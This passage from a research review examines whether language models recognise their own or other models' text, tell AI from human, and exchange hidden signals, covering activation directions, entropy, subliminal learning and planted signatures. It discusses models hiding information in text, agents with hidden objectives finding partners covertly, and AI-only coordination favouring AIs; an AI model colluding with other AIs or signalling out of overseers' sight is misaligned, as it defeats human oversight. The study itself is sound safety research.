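| Continuations of existing texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every collection except the Wikipedia answers, while the base model never did. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model learns what its own writing is like during post-training, from experience with the answers it is supposed to give. The length results support this. Both models used length to choose between the texts in a pair, but the chat model correctly identified the longer ones as its own, while the base model attributed them to someone else.

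The chat model didn't appear to rely on perplexity to recognise its own text. When its continuations were paired with the human originals, they had the lower perplexity 99% of the time, so always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right almost every time. The model usually did worse than this rule would have done, and no correlation between its choices and perplexity was above 0.16. A model may therefore have a reliable clue to authorship in its own probabilities and fail to use it when answering.

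Recognition this weak would not be enough for the selective helpers in the previous section. Suppose a helper recognised 65.8% of fellow helpers, the chat model's best result, and mistook 34.2% of defectors for helpers. It would then be 1.9 times as likely to help a fellow helper as a defector, but it would need to be more than twice as likely, even if half the population were helpers. Larger models may do better. Ackerman and Panickssery report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Llama 3 8B on the same kind of test.

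### An activation direction for authorship

Reported recognition is a model's answer when asked whether it wrote a text. Internal recognition is a measurable difference between how the model processes its own text and how it processes other text, whether or not its answer reflects that difference. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for such a difference in the chat model's activations.

At each layer of a network, the activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space. Moving along it raises some of the numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions. To find a direction for authorship, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts, each consisting of one text by the model and one by a human, that the model had attributed correctly. They then subtracted the average activations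 for the human texts from the average for the model's own:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{human}}$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer and *n* for the number of pairs. The researchers also removed any part of *v* that only favoured particular answer words, such as "A", "yes" or "my".

When the researchers added a suitable multiple of *v* to the activations in the middle layers, the model claimed to have written every text, including those by humans. When they subtracted it, the model denied writing any. The effect carried over to ordinary conversation. Asked who might have written a news report on election lawsuits, the unaltered model suggested a journalist, but with *v* added it said it had written the report itself. The model also seems to use this direction when its activations haven't been altered. After the researchers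 removed the direction, the share of texts that the model claimed fell from about 50% to under 30%, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

In one test, the researchers added *v* to the activations for the text being judged but not to those for the answer. The model became more likely to say that it had written the text, which makes it less plausible that *v* only pushes the model towards a certain answer.

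But *v* may represent something broader than "I wrote this". Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and unpleasant or technical texts activated it least. Many developers train their chatbots to write in a cheerful, conversational way. The researchers also derived *v* by comparing the model's text with human text, and the model could hardly tell its own text from that of other chat models when the lengths were equalised. So *v* might largely mean "a chatbot wrote this". If so, it could matter more for an AI in-group than a true sense of authorship would, because it could cover agents from different companies. Testing this would require measuring how strongly *v* responds to text by other companies' chatbots.

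### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A second internal measure is how certain a model is about the next token. The entropy of its predictions is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

where *p*ᵥ is the probability it gives to token *v*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model is certain of the next token, entropy is 0. If it considers two tokens equally likely and rules out all others, entropy is 0.69, and with six equally likely tokens it is 1.79. Perplexity depends on the tokens that a text actually contains, whereas entropy depends only on the model's predictions before it sees the next token.

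In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report that the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own side of a conversation and 1.74 on web pages. The second figure is roughly the entropy of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. Web pages differ from a chatbot's answers in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about recognition. A better test used five chat models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model read all the answers and had lower entropy on its own than on any other model's.

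This was true of all five models, so the reason can't be that one model writes unusually predictable text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference when it read the chat version's answers. The difference also depended on model size. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

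This pattern could arise without any representation of authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that an unexpected token makes a model less certain of what follows. They kept a text fixed, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how much the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

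*S* is the surprise of the added token, the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it. When a model samples its own text, *S* equals *H* on average, so the first term on the right averages out to about zero. Text by another author tends to contain more tokens to which the model had given a low probability, which pushes the entropy up. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in a chat, so in a chat the entropy fell even when *S* equalled *H*. A model may therefore become more certain when reading its own wording simply because that wording is unsurprising. Asvin G. and Lindsey also altered the activations that track surprise, and the entropy rose or fell with them.

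Even so, a model responds to its own text in this way without being asked. The chat model that Ackerman and Panickssery tested made little use of perplexity when it answered questions about authorship, yet in the larger models the familiarity of a text affects every prediction. These findings are compatible because the first is about how a model answers questions and the second is about how it continues a text.

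### When the text comes from a copy

In most of these experiments, the model read its own text as if it had just written it. A chat model's input marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. The difference in entropy was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. An agent typically receives messages from a copy of itself in the user's turn or as the output of a tool. With Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was smaller in the user's turn but did not disappear.

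This difference might disappear in other models, depending on their training. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced when it emerged in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The base model showed no difference. After the developers trained it on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy on its own text in the user's turn. The user-turn difference reversed after the developers further trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Two agents built on a later version might therefore find each other's messages familiar, while two built on an early version might not.

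Instructions matter too. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B to play one of several characters, such as a pirate or a scientist, and then had it read the resulting text while playing the same character or a different one. Entropy was lower when the characters matched, and lowest when the model both wrote and read as its usual assistant self. Text by a different model raised entropy further, though by varying amounts. If one copy negotiates as a blunt buyer and another as a charming seller, each may find the other's messages less familiar than we would expect from a test with the default assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not study agents whose own text alternates with documents and tool outputs, which is how many agents work.

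### Registering a text without reporting it

A model can evidently respond to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, for example, activations along the authorship direction differed between human text and the chat model's kind of text, much as they did in the chat model. But these differences were unrelated to the base model's answers about authorship, which were no better than guesses. In the chat model, stronger activation was weakly correlated (0.11 to 0.15) with a higher probability of claiming the text. Post-training seems to have connected information the model already had to the question of who wrote the text.

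Asvin G. and Lindsey tested how Llama 3.1 70B responds to prefills, which are words that someone else puts at the start of a model's response and that the model then continues as if they were its own. For example, they asked the model to think of a food and explain why it found it interesting, but began its response with "Haggis is". Such a prefill raised the model's entropy for the rest of the response, compared with the same words after a request to describe haggis. The model could also report prefills when asked, after it had finished, whether somebody had prefilled the beginning. With prefills on five subjects that it could reliably detect, it gave the correct answer a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99.

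Asvin G. and Lindsey tested how the model reached this verdict by changing its stored record of the request. A model saves intermediate results for each token it processes and reuses them later. The researchers replaced the results for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis", so that the request appeared to match the prefill. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the other. The replacement worked even when made after the response was complete, which suggests that the model compared the request with the response only when it had to give its verdict.

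The researchers then split the effect of this change into two parts. The part connected with surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest was enough to reverse it. So the signal that makes a model more certain when it reads its own text is not the one it uses to report a prefill. Asking a model whether it noticed something could therefore miss a response that measuring its entropy would find.

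Detecting a prefill is not quite the same as recognising an author. The words "Haggis is" came from the model's own answer to a different request. The model was correct to call them a prefill because it had not begun this response with them, even though it had written them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lindsey found something similar in Claude models. When he placed an unrelated word in a model's response and asked about it, the model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had first added the corresponding concept to its earlier activations.

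This kind of report depends on a record of what the model was about to write. An agent reading a message from a copy has no such record for that message, so it would have to rely on style or familiarity. Familiarity lowers entropy in large chat models, and a chatbot-like style may activate the authorship direction, but none of these experiments tested whether either effect changes how an agent treats its counterpart. Researchers could measure entropy and activation of the authorship direction while an agent reads offers in the bargaining game, then check whether it gives better terms to the players whose offers produce the stronger response. An agent might give those players better terms and still answer "no" when asked whether it had recognised anyone.

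## Tests of whether models can identify other models and tell AI from human

An AI in-group could include many different models, so its members would need to recognise text that neither they nor their copies wrote. To test this, researchers ask one model to identify what wrote a text that another model produced. The models of 2025 were poor at this, but some models of late 2026 are very good at it, at least with texts of several hundred words.

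### Naming the family behind an answer

Choi and colleagues use the term "interlocutor awareness" for a model's ability to infer who its partner is and what that partner is like. They tested nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. As targets, all nine answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, which covered mathematics, programming, news summaries, general dialogue, elections and moral dilemmas. Models from the same group also served as identifiers, which read one answer at a time and chose either a family from a list or "cannot identify".

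Identifiers did best on their own family. Across the datasets, many of them named it correctly more than 90% of the time, which sounds far more impressive than the F1 of 0.37 that GPT models achieved on mathematics. But a model can achieve both by naming its own family almost every time. The 90% is recall, which ignores false claims. If a GPT model had a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.37, its precision would be

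$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{recall}}{2 \times \text{recall} - F_1} = \frac{0.37 \times 0.90}{1.80 - 0.37} \approx 0.23$$

So only 23% of its "GPT" answers would be correct. Always answering "GPT" would do almost as well, with a precision of 22% and an F1 of 0.36, because two of the nine targets were GPT models.

GPT models do seem to over-claim in this way. In an appendix check by Choi and colleagues, GPT identifiers had an F1 of 0.34 for their own family and between 0 and 0.02 for the other four. Shuffling the order of the options hardly changed the scores. This rules out a preference for a particular letter, but not for the name "GPT", which a model could still choose wherever it appears in the list.

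The Claude models probably detected some differences. In the same check, their F1 scores were 0.42 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT and 0.26 for Mistral. Choosing between "Claude" and "GPT" at random would have scored about 0.31 for each. They almost never identified DeepSeek or Llama.

Models with stronger reasoning scored 2 to 6.5 points higher on families other than their own. They may notice subtler patterns, or they may have seen more text by other models because their training data is more recent. Identifying the exact model or its size was mostly too hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the exact model for between 0% and 26% of programs, depending on the target. It chose the right size category out of four for 75% of the programs by its smaller relative, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did no better on programs by other families than the 25% expected from guessing.

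### Conversations and tailored explanations

An agent in a negotiation can learn about its counterpart by talking to it. Choi and colleagues imitated this by letting identifiers chat with a target for up to three turns. They told each identifier that its partner was another AI and asked it to look for clues to the partner's identity without asking directly. Most identifiers did better with more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that later turns may have led these models to abandon correct guesses.

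Some of these results use a generous measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* conversations leads to a correct answer. A model that identified a target correctly in three of 20 conversations, slightly worse than guessing at random among the six families, would have a pass@10 of 89%. The success rate for single conversations is more relevant to negotiation, where an agent usually has just one conversation and can't check its guess. Models with stronger reasoning did better than others in their family on both measures.

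Choi and colleagues had one model (the sender) explain mathematics problems to another (the solver), and found that naming the solver could change the explanation. When o4-mini was told the solver was a small Mistral model, it wrote a more detailed explanation that nearly gave the answer away, whereas its explanation for an unnamed solver was shorter and less structured. Strong solvers gained almost nothing from being named, and naming the solver made little difference when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the sender. The prompt also told the sender to consider the solver's "capabilities and characteristics", so it is unclear whether the senders would have adapted without that instruction.

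### What trained classifiers find in the same kind of text

A classifier trained on plenty of labelled examples gives a practical upper bound for these tests, because it shows how much identifying information a text contains. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source of about half the responses from their first token alone. Its accuracy rose with the length of the text but levelled off after about 256 tokens.

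Making responses shorter or plainer did not hide the source either. Accuracy at telling four open-weight models apart fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt limited responses to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it banned lists, bold text and other formatting. Classifiers trained on one set of prompts were still 88% to 99% accurate on three other sets. But with only ten training examples, accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing, so a reader who hasn't seen many examples can't use most of the identifying information.

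Labelled examples in a prompt can also help a language model identify which model family wrote a text. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested this on analyses of political statements, written by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models, with the names removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right family out of four 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% with 40. Llama 3.3 70B was close to chance without examples and reached only 38.7% with them. Claude did not succeed by attributing too many analyses to its own family, since it identified Gemini's analyses (F1 of 0.88) better than its own family's (0.76).

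A model may also be able to tell two styles apart without knowing which model each belongs to. *Style, Not Self* (2026) showed models two programs and asked which of them a named model had written. On two pairs of models, every judge did worse than chance, because it consistently attached the wrong name to a style it could distinguish. The highest accuracy was 82%, on a pair that could be told apart 89% of the time by program length alone. An agent with this problem could still group its counterparts by style, but it would misidentify the models in each group.

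### Naming the developer without a list

The newest models can tell when a text comes from one of the largest developers' models without being given a list of options or examples. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five identifiers then read one text at a time and guessed which model had written it. The table shows how often they were right about the developer and about the exact model.

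| Identifier | Developer, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Developer, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first three identifiers were right about nearly all the texts from three different companies, so they can't have done this by always naming their own developer. The other two mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", much as the GPT models of 2025 had answered "GPT", which shows that a recent model can still over-claim.

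The three best identifiers cited broadly the same features for each developer's models. According to their explanations, GPT models hedge their claims and leave out the comma before the last item in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models use many adjectives and mix curly with straight quotation marks. A one-line offer in a bargaining game would contain few of these features.

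High recall again makes the answers look more reliable than they are. Only about 38% of the texts came from the three large developers, but the identifiers also attributed many of the rest to them. If Opus 5.5 attributed every text it got wrong to these three, its answers naming one of them would be right only about 43% of the time. This figure would be higher wherever most agents run on the large developers' models.

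Some of these errors may reflect real similarities between models. The three best identifiers each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, to Claude. They also found Claude's dry wit in these texts, but rarely in those by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Desai and colleagues note that this fits Anthropic's claim that several Chinese companies had trained models on Claude's outputs. A Claude agent that favoured its own family and made this mistake would also favour Kimi K3, even if Kimi K3 did not favour Claude. The mistake would not matter for an agent that favoured AIs in general.

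### Judging whether the other party is human

For an AI in-group, the more important question is whether a counterpart is an AI at all. In a Turing test, a person tries to tell a human from a machine by questioning them. In 1996, Watt proposed an inverted version in which the machine is the judge. The machine passes if it gets the same distinctions right and wrong as a human judge does, according to *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024).

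*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) built a test of this kind from transcripts of earlier Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then said which was the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people took it for the human 73% of the time.

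Hager and colleagues gave models 557 pairs of conversation transcripts and asked which one in each pair was with a human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while the people who had held the conversations were right 54.6% of the time. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing. The commercial detector GPTZero was right 89.4% of the time.

The persona, an introverted student who was into internet culture, made the AI much harder for both models and people to identify. Opus 4.6 was right in 95.8% of the pairs where the AI had no persona, but in only 59.0% of those where it had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and people's fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the wording, was hardly affected.

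In the earlier example, when half the population helps, selective helping is worthwhile only if a helper is more than twice as likely to help a fellow helper as a defector. Suppose all the helpers are AIs, all the defectors are humans, and a helper faces one of each and helps whichever one Opus 4.6 would judge to be the AI. At these rates, it is 23 times as likely to help the AI as the human when the AI has no persona, but only 1.4 times as likely when the AI has the persona, which is too low for selective helping to be worthwhile. Other agents could therefore have trouble recognising agents whose users tell them to sound human.

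Ordinary conversations may be harder to judge than these transcripts, in which people asked questions designed to expose the AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked in groups of three and then judged whether their teammates were human. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI, which is close to chance. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), models judged which players were human by reading messages from a social deduction game, in which players try to work out who is hiding something. The models beat chance but did much worse than people.

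Long documents are much easier to classify. Desai and colleagues tested models on more than 36,000 documents averaging about 750 words. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The weak results of earlier studies are therefore a poor guide to current models.

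Some texts have both a human and an AI author, for example when a person asks a model to polish a message. Desai and colleagues asked models separately who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. When a person supplied the ideas and a model the wording, Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human 99% of the time and the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. When people retold a model's story in their own words, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to an AI 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. In the bargaining game, a human who used a model to word her offers could therefore look like an AI to one agent and like a human to another.

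### Models newer than the identifier

A model's training data ends at a cut-off date, so it can't contain text by models that did not yet exist. Choi and colleagues asked models to name the model family that produced a text. The identifying models were right for 33.8% of texts by models released before their own cut-off, and for 14.9% of texts by models released later. Guessing among the five families would give 20%.

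This comparison probably overstates the effect of the cut-off, because part of the gap may be due to the quality of the identifiers. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models had cut-offs in 2023, before any target was released, so all their answers counted towards the 14.9%. The 33.8% came only from identifiers with later cut-offs, which included the strongest models in the study.

By late 2026, models could often identify a new model's developer but not the model itself. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer almost every time, even for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it. It named the exact model for about half the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. The identifying models usually named an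 older model by the same developer instead. An agent could therefore recognise that a new model came from a familiar company but be unable to tell a copy of itself from an older model by the same developer.

A developer's style can also change too much for this to work. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5 texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6 texts to their developer, Moonshot, but attributed nearly all texts by the next version, K3, to Claude.

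Telling AI from human depends less on having seen the particular model. On 200 stories from after the identifiers' training cut-offs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. This may not hold for conversations, because the best judges that Hager and colleagues tested were newer than the AIs in the transcripts and may have seen text by those AIs in training. Nobody yet knows whether these judges would do as well against AIs of their own generation.

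Models are also better at identifying human authors they are familiar with. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The share was 76% for reviewers whose names it had rated as very familiar and zero for those it had rated as unknown. An agent may therefore be able to identify a well-known human counterpart by name but only classify a stranger as human or AI.

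### Search and other outside information

Web search could make up for an early cut-off. Choi and colleagues expect it to make identification easier, because a model could look up what newer models are like, but they did not test this. Desai and colleagues deliberately gave the models doing the identifying no web access. With search, a model could at least look up which other models exist and avoid mistakes like GPT-5's belief that there was no GPT-5. It could also find sample texts, which may help more than a description. In Dietrich's test, giving Claude 40 labelled samples removed nearly all of its errors.

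Agents also have access to information unrelated to style. In an early run, Desai and colleagues used Claude through a programming tool and asked it to name the author of a text the account owner had written. Claude quoted the owner's email address, which the tool had given it. The researchers then ran nearly all their tests without the tool. An agent at work might find its counterpart's identity in a file name, an account name or a log.

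Dietrich notes that Gemini models may mention in their analyses that Google trained them, which reveals their identity to a counterpart even if names are removed from the prompt.

### When nobody asks the question

In all these identification tests, researchers asked the model who or what had written a text. Choi and colleagues also told the identifiers in their conversations that the partner was an AI. The results show that models can identify a text's source, the first of the four steps from recognition to coordination, but not that they do so unprompted, which is the second step.

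The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer could provide evidence that they identify other models or people unprompted. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, analysed such reasoning in games where two players had to name the same thing, such as a city, or different things. Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy or a person substantially changed what they wrote about that player's identity, but had little effect on the outcomes. However, the standard prompt already said that the other player was "another LLM", and the players exchanged no messages from which they could identify each other. Their remarks about the other player could therefore only be responses to the prompt or assumptions.

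A better test would use a game with messages and no labels, such as the three-player bargaining game. Researchers could look for passages where an agent asks who its counterparts are, then check whether its guesses are correct and whether its offers fit those guesses. If the reasoning never mentioned identity, that would be weaker evidence, because a model can respond to a text's familiarity without reporting it.

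## Signals that pass between models

The habits that give a model away in authorship tests, such as the missing commas in GPT's lists, are by-products of how it writes. A signal is something a sender includes because of its effect on a receiver. The word "certainly" is probably a signal if an agent uses it only when another agent might be reading, but it is a by-product, however much it reveals, if the agent uses it just as often when only people will read it.

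"I can accept six points" conveys content, in this case an offer, whereas "I am an AI" conveys the sender's identity. An AI in-group depends on information about identity. Researchers have found several ways for information to pass between models without people noticing, but most of this information was not about identity, and where it was, people had planted it. These findings are therefore weak evidence that models could find each other in the same ways.

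### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student can also pick up traits of the teacher that are unrelated to those outputs.

In one experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had it generate data consisting only of numbers. In a typical exercise, this "teacher" model continued a short list such as "192, 437, 362". The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on the rest, without the prompt about owls. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the research, reports that students mentioned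 the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Code transmitted traits as well as numbers did, and a teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on that tendency.

Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of existing text, and their preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text contradicted it.

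More complicated traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned to imitate the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none with men's names. A rule such as "offer AIs better terms" might spread in the same way, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test such a rule.

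### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. Tang, Anand and Paulo explain this result in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026).

A simplified version shows why. Suppose training on owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. This also changes its output on an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, by about *J*·Δ, where *J* lists how strongly that output depends on each weight. A student that still has the original weights treats this difference as an error. It corrects the error by changing its own weights by η(*J*·Δ)*J*, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether the two changes point the same way, we multiply them weight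 by weight and add up the results:

$$\Delta \cdot \eta (J \cdot \Delta) J = \eta (J \cdot \Delta)^2 \geq 0$$

Because a square can't be negative, a small step of imitation never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its preference for owls depends on them with strengths 3 and 1. Training on owls raises the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, which increases the preference by 1. If the number output depends on the weights with strengths 1 and 2, it shifts by 0.5. Training a student with the same starting weights on this output, with a learning rate η of 0.1, raises its weights by 0.05 and 0.10. Its preference for owls increases by 0.25, although it was trained only on numbers. In a student with different starting weights, the numbers and the preference would depend on the weights differently, so the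 same training could raise, lower or not change the preference.

This result doesn't quite cover the experiment with GPT-4.1, in which a prompt made the teacher express a love of owls without changing its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such a prompt acts roughly like an activation direction added inside the teacher, and that the student learns to add a similar direction itself.

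Tests with unrelated models mostly support the idea that a shared starting point matters. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. After learning from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, Qwen students named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

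Tang and colleagues did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared them with controls trained on an unbiased model's lists. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the target animal, and how much the probability rose for those students. All the models were versions of Pythia, a small base model, except in the last row.

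| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

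The last column leaves out students that didn't beat every control, so the typical rise between unrelated models was smaller than the column shows. Among OLMo models, copies again had the strongest effect on each other, but sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing neither weights nor training data. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other, so its strength doesn't depend only on how closely two models are related.

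Copies of the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage when students learned from its probabilities for every possible next token instead of its number lists. But these probabilities cover words such as "bear", so they directly revealed part of the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities in a variant of this experiment. Almost none of the preference then passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between copies.

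Preferences can also pass between model families through a teacher model's answers to everyday questions, even after researchers have filtered out references to the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that these answers keep faint traces of the preference, which people and models can often detect by reading them. Any reader could pick up this leaked content, including a model unrelated to the teacher.

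### How fragile the effect is

Even between copies, the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restrictive form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that limits how the weights can change.

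Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded from similar results that the effect is a fragile product of this training method. They also found that the effect depends on the prompt. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under the standard prompt "You are Qwen" later mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

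The effect isn't confined to LoRA, however. Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small model when they trained all its weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms that the effect is real but finds that some models don't show it.

### Transmission without recognition

In subliminal learning, traits pass most easily between closely related models, but the student does not identify its teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights to fit the numbers, whoever wrote them, and the student also acquires the teacher's preference if the two models are similar enough internally. An unrelated student learns from the numbers too, but usually without acquiring the preference.

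An agent in a negotiation normally reads messages without any change to its weights. The training experiments give no reason to expect that an agent sent a list of numbers by an owl-loving copy of itself would notice the sender was a copy, let alone offer it better terms. A related effect may occur during interaction, since *Mind Viruses* (2026) cites a study in which one agent shifted the dispositions of others without either side noticing. Even so, a shift in an agent's dispositions doesn't mean it has learned who it is dealing with.

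Subliminal learning could still contribute to AI-only coordination by giving related models the same dispositions, so that they act alike without identifying each other.

### A signature that people plant

Other researchers have deliberately made text carry information about identity. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, they added a fixed random pattern to a model's activations while it wrote, changing only 0.3% of the numbers at one layer. An unaltered copy of the model then read the text, and a small classifier checked that copy's activations for traces of the pattern. The study reports over 98% accuracy across several tests. In one test, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B wrote with different patterns, and the classifier correctly identified which copy wrote 99.1% of the texts, or 89.3% after a separate program had paraphrased them.

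This is more specific than recognition by style, which can't tell apart two copies with identical instructions. The researchers found no obvious oddities in the marked texts, so a human reader would probably not notice the marks.

But people chose the pattern, added it and trained the classifier that found it. The classifier also needed the reading model's activations, which an agent doesn't see when it reads a message. Accuracy was close to chance for the first few tokens of a text, so a one-line offer would reveal little. It also fell to chance when a model with a different architecture had written the text, a limit the researchers compare to subliminal learning. Anyone who obtained the pattern could forge the signature. The researchers did not test whether the signature changes how a model responds to the text.

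### Numbers exchanged during a game

Agents could also develop their own signals while they interact. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play the prisoner's dilemma and three other two-player games, either once or for ten rounds. The prompt made each agent cooperative or selfish. Some pairs exchanged messages in English and others exchanged none. In further versions, each agent wrote ten numbers per round, either to communicate with the other agent or for no stated purpose. A final control used computer-generated random numbers.

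The agents' numbers showed a clear pattern only when the prompt told them to communicate. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the numbers scored 0.39 with this instruction and 0.96 without it, on a scale from 0 (always the same number) to 1 (completely random). The pattern may not have been a message, because the agents tended to favour numbers that appeared among the game's payoffs, and they could have copied these without conveying anything.

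When a cooperative and a selfish agent played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, both English messages and ordinary decimal numbers reduced cooperation. Between two selfish agents, only English messages increased cooperation. GPT-4o played both sides in every game, so these results can't show whether either agent could tell from the numbers what kind of model it was facing.

Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can hide information in ordinary text when prompted to. *Despite Instructions* (2026) cites later work in which models did so without being given a code. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), some agents with a hidden objective found willing partners without declaring themselves.

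### What a spontaneous "I am an AI" would take

An agent can always name itself openly, as some did in the incidents of 2026, but then people can read the message too. A hidden signal works only if the receiver already knows what to look for. In Robson's secret handshake, every mutant inherits both the signal and the response to it, whereas agents from different companies do not inherit a shared signal and response from each other.

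Even agents that know they are copies may fail to agree on a signal. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers told two agents that the same language model was playing both roles. If the model consistently treated one convention as natural, its copies could have settled on it and earned the full reward, but they coordinated less well than they had before being told. The agents tended to justify whichever convention they had chosen as the only natural one.

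A spontaneous signal of identity would have to come from an agent with an ordinary task, such as dividing 12 points, and no instruction to communicate secretly. The signal would have to convey that the sender is an AI, and the receiver would have to understand this from the text alone, without further training or a classifier reading its activations. Subliminal learning doesn't meet these conditions because it passes on a trait by changing the student's weights. The activation signature doesn't meet them because it depends on people at both ends, and the patterned numbers don't because they appeared only on instruction.

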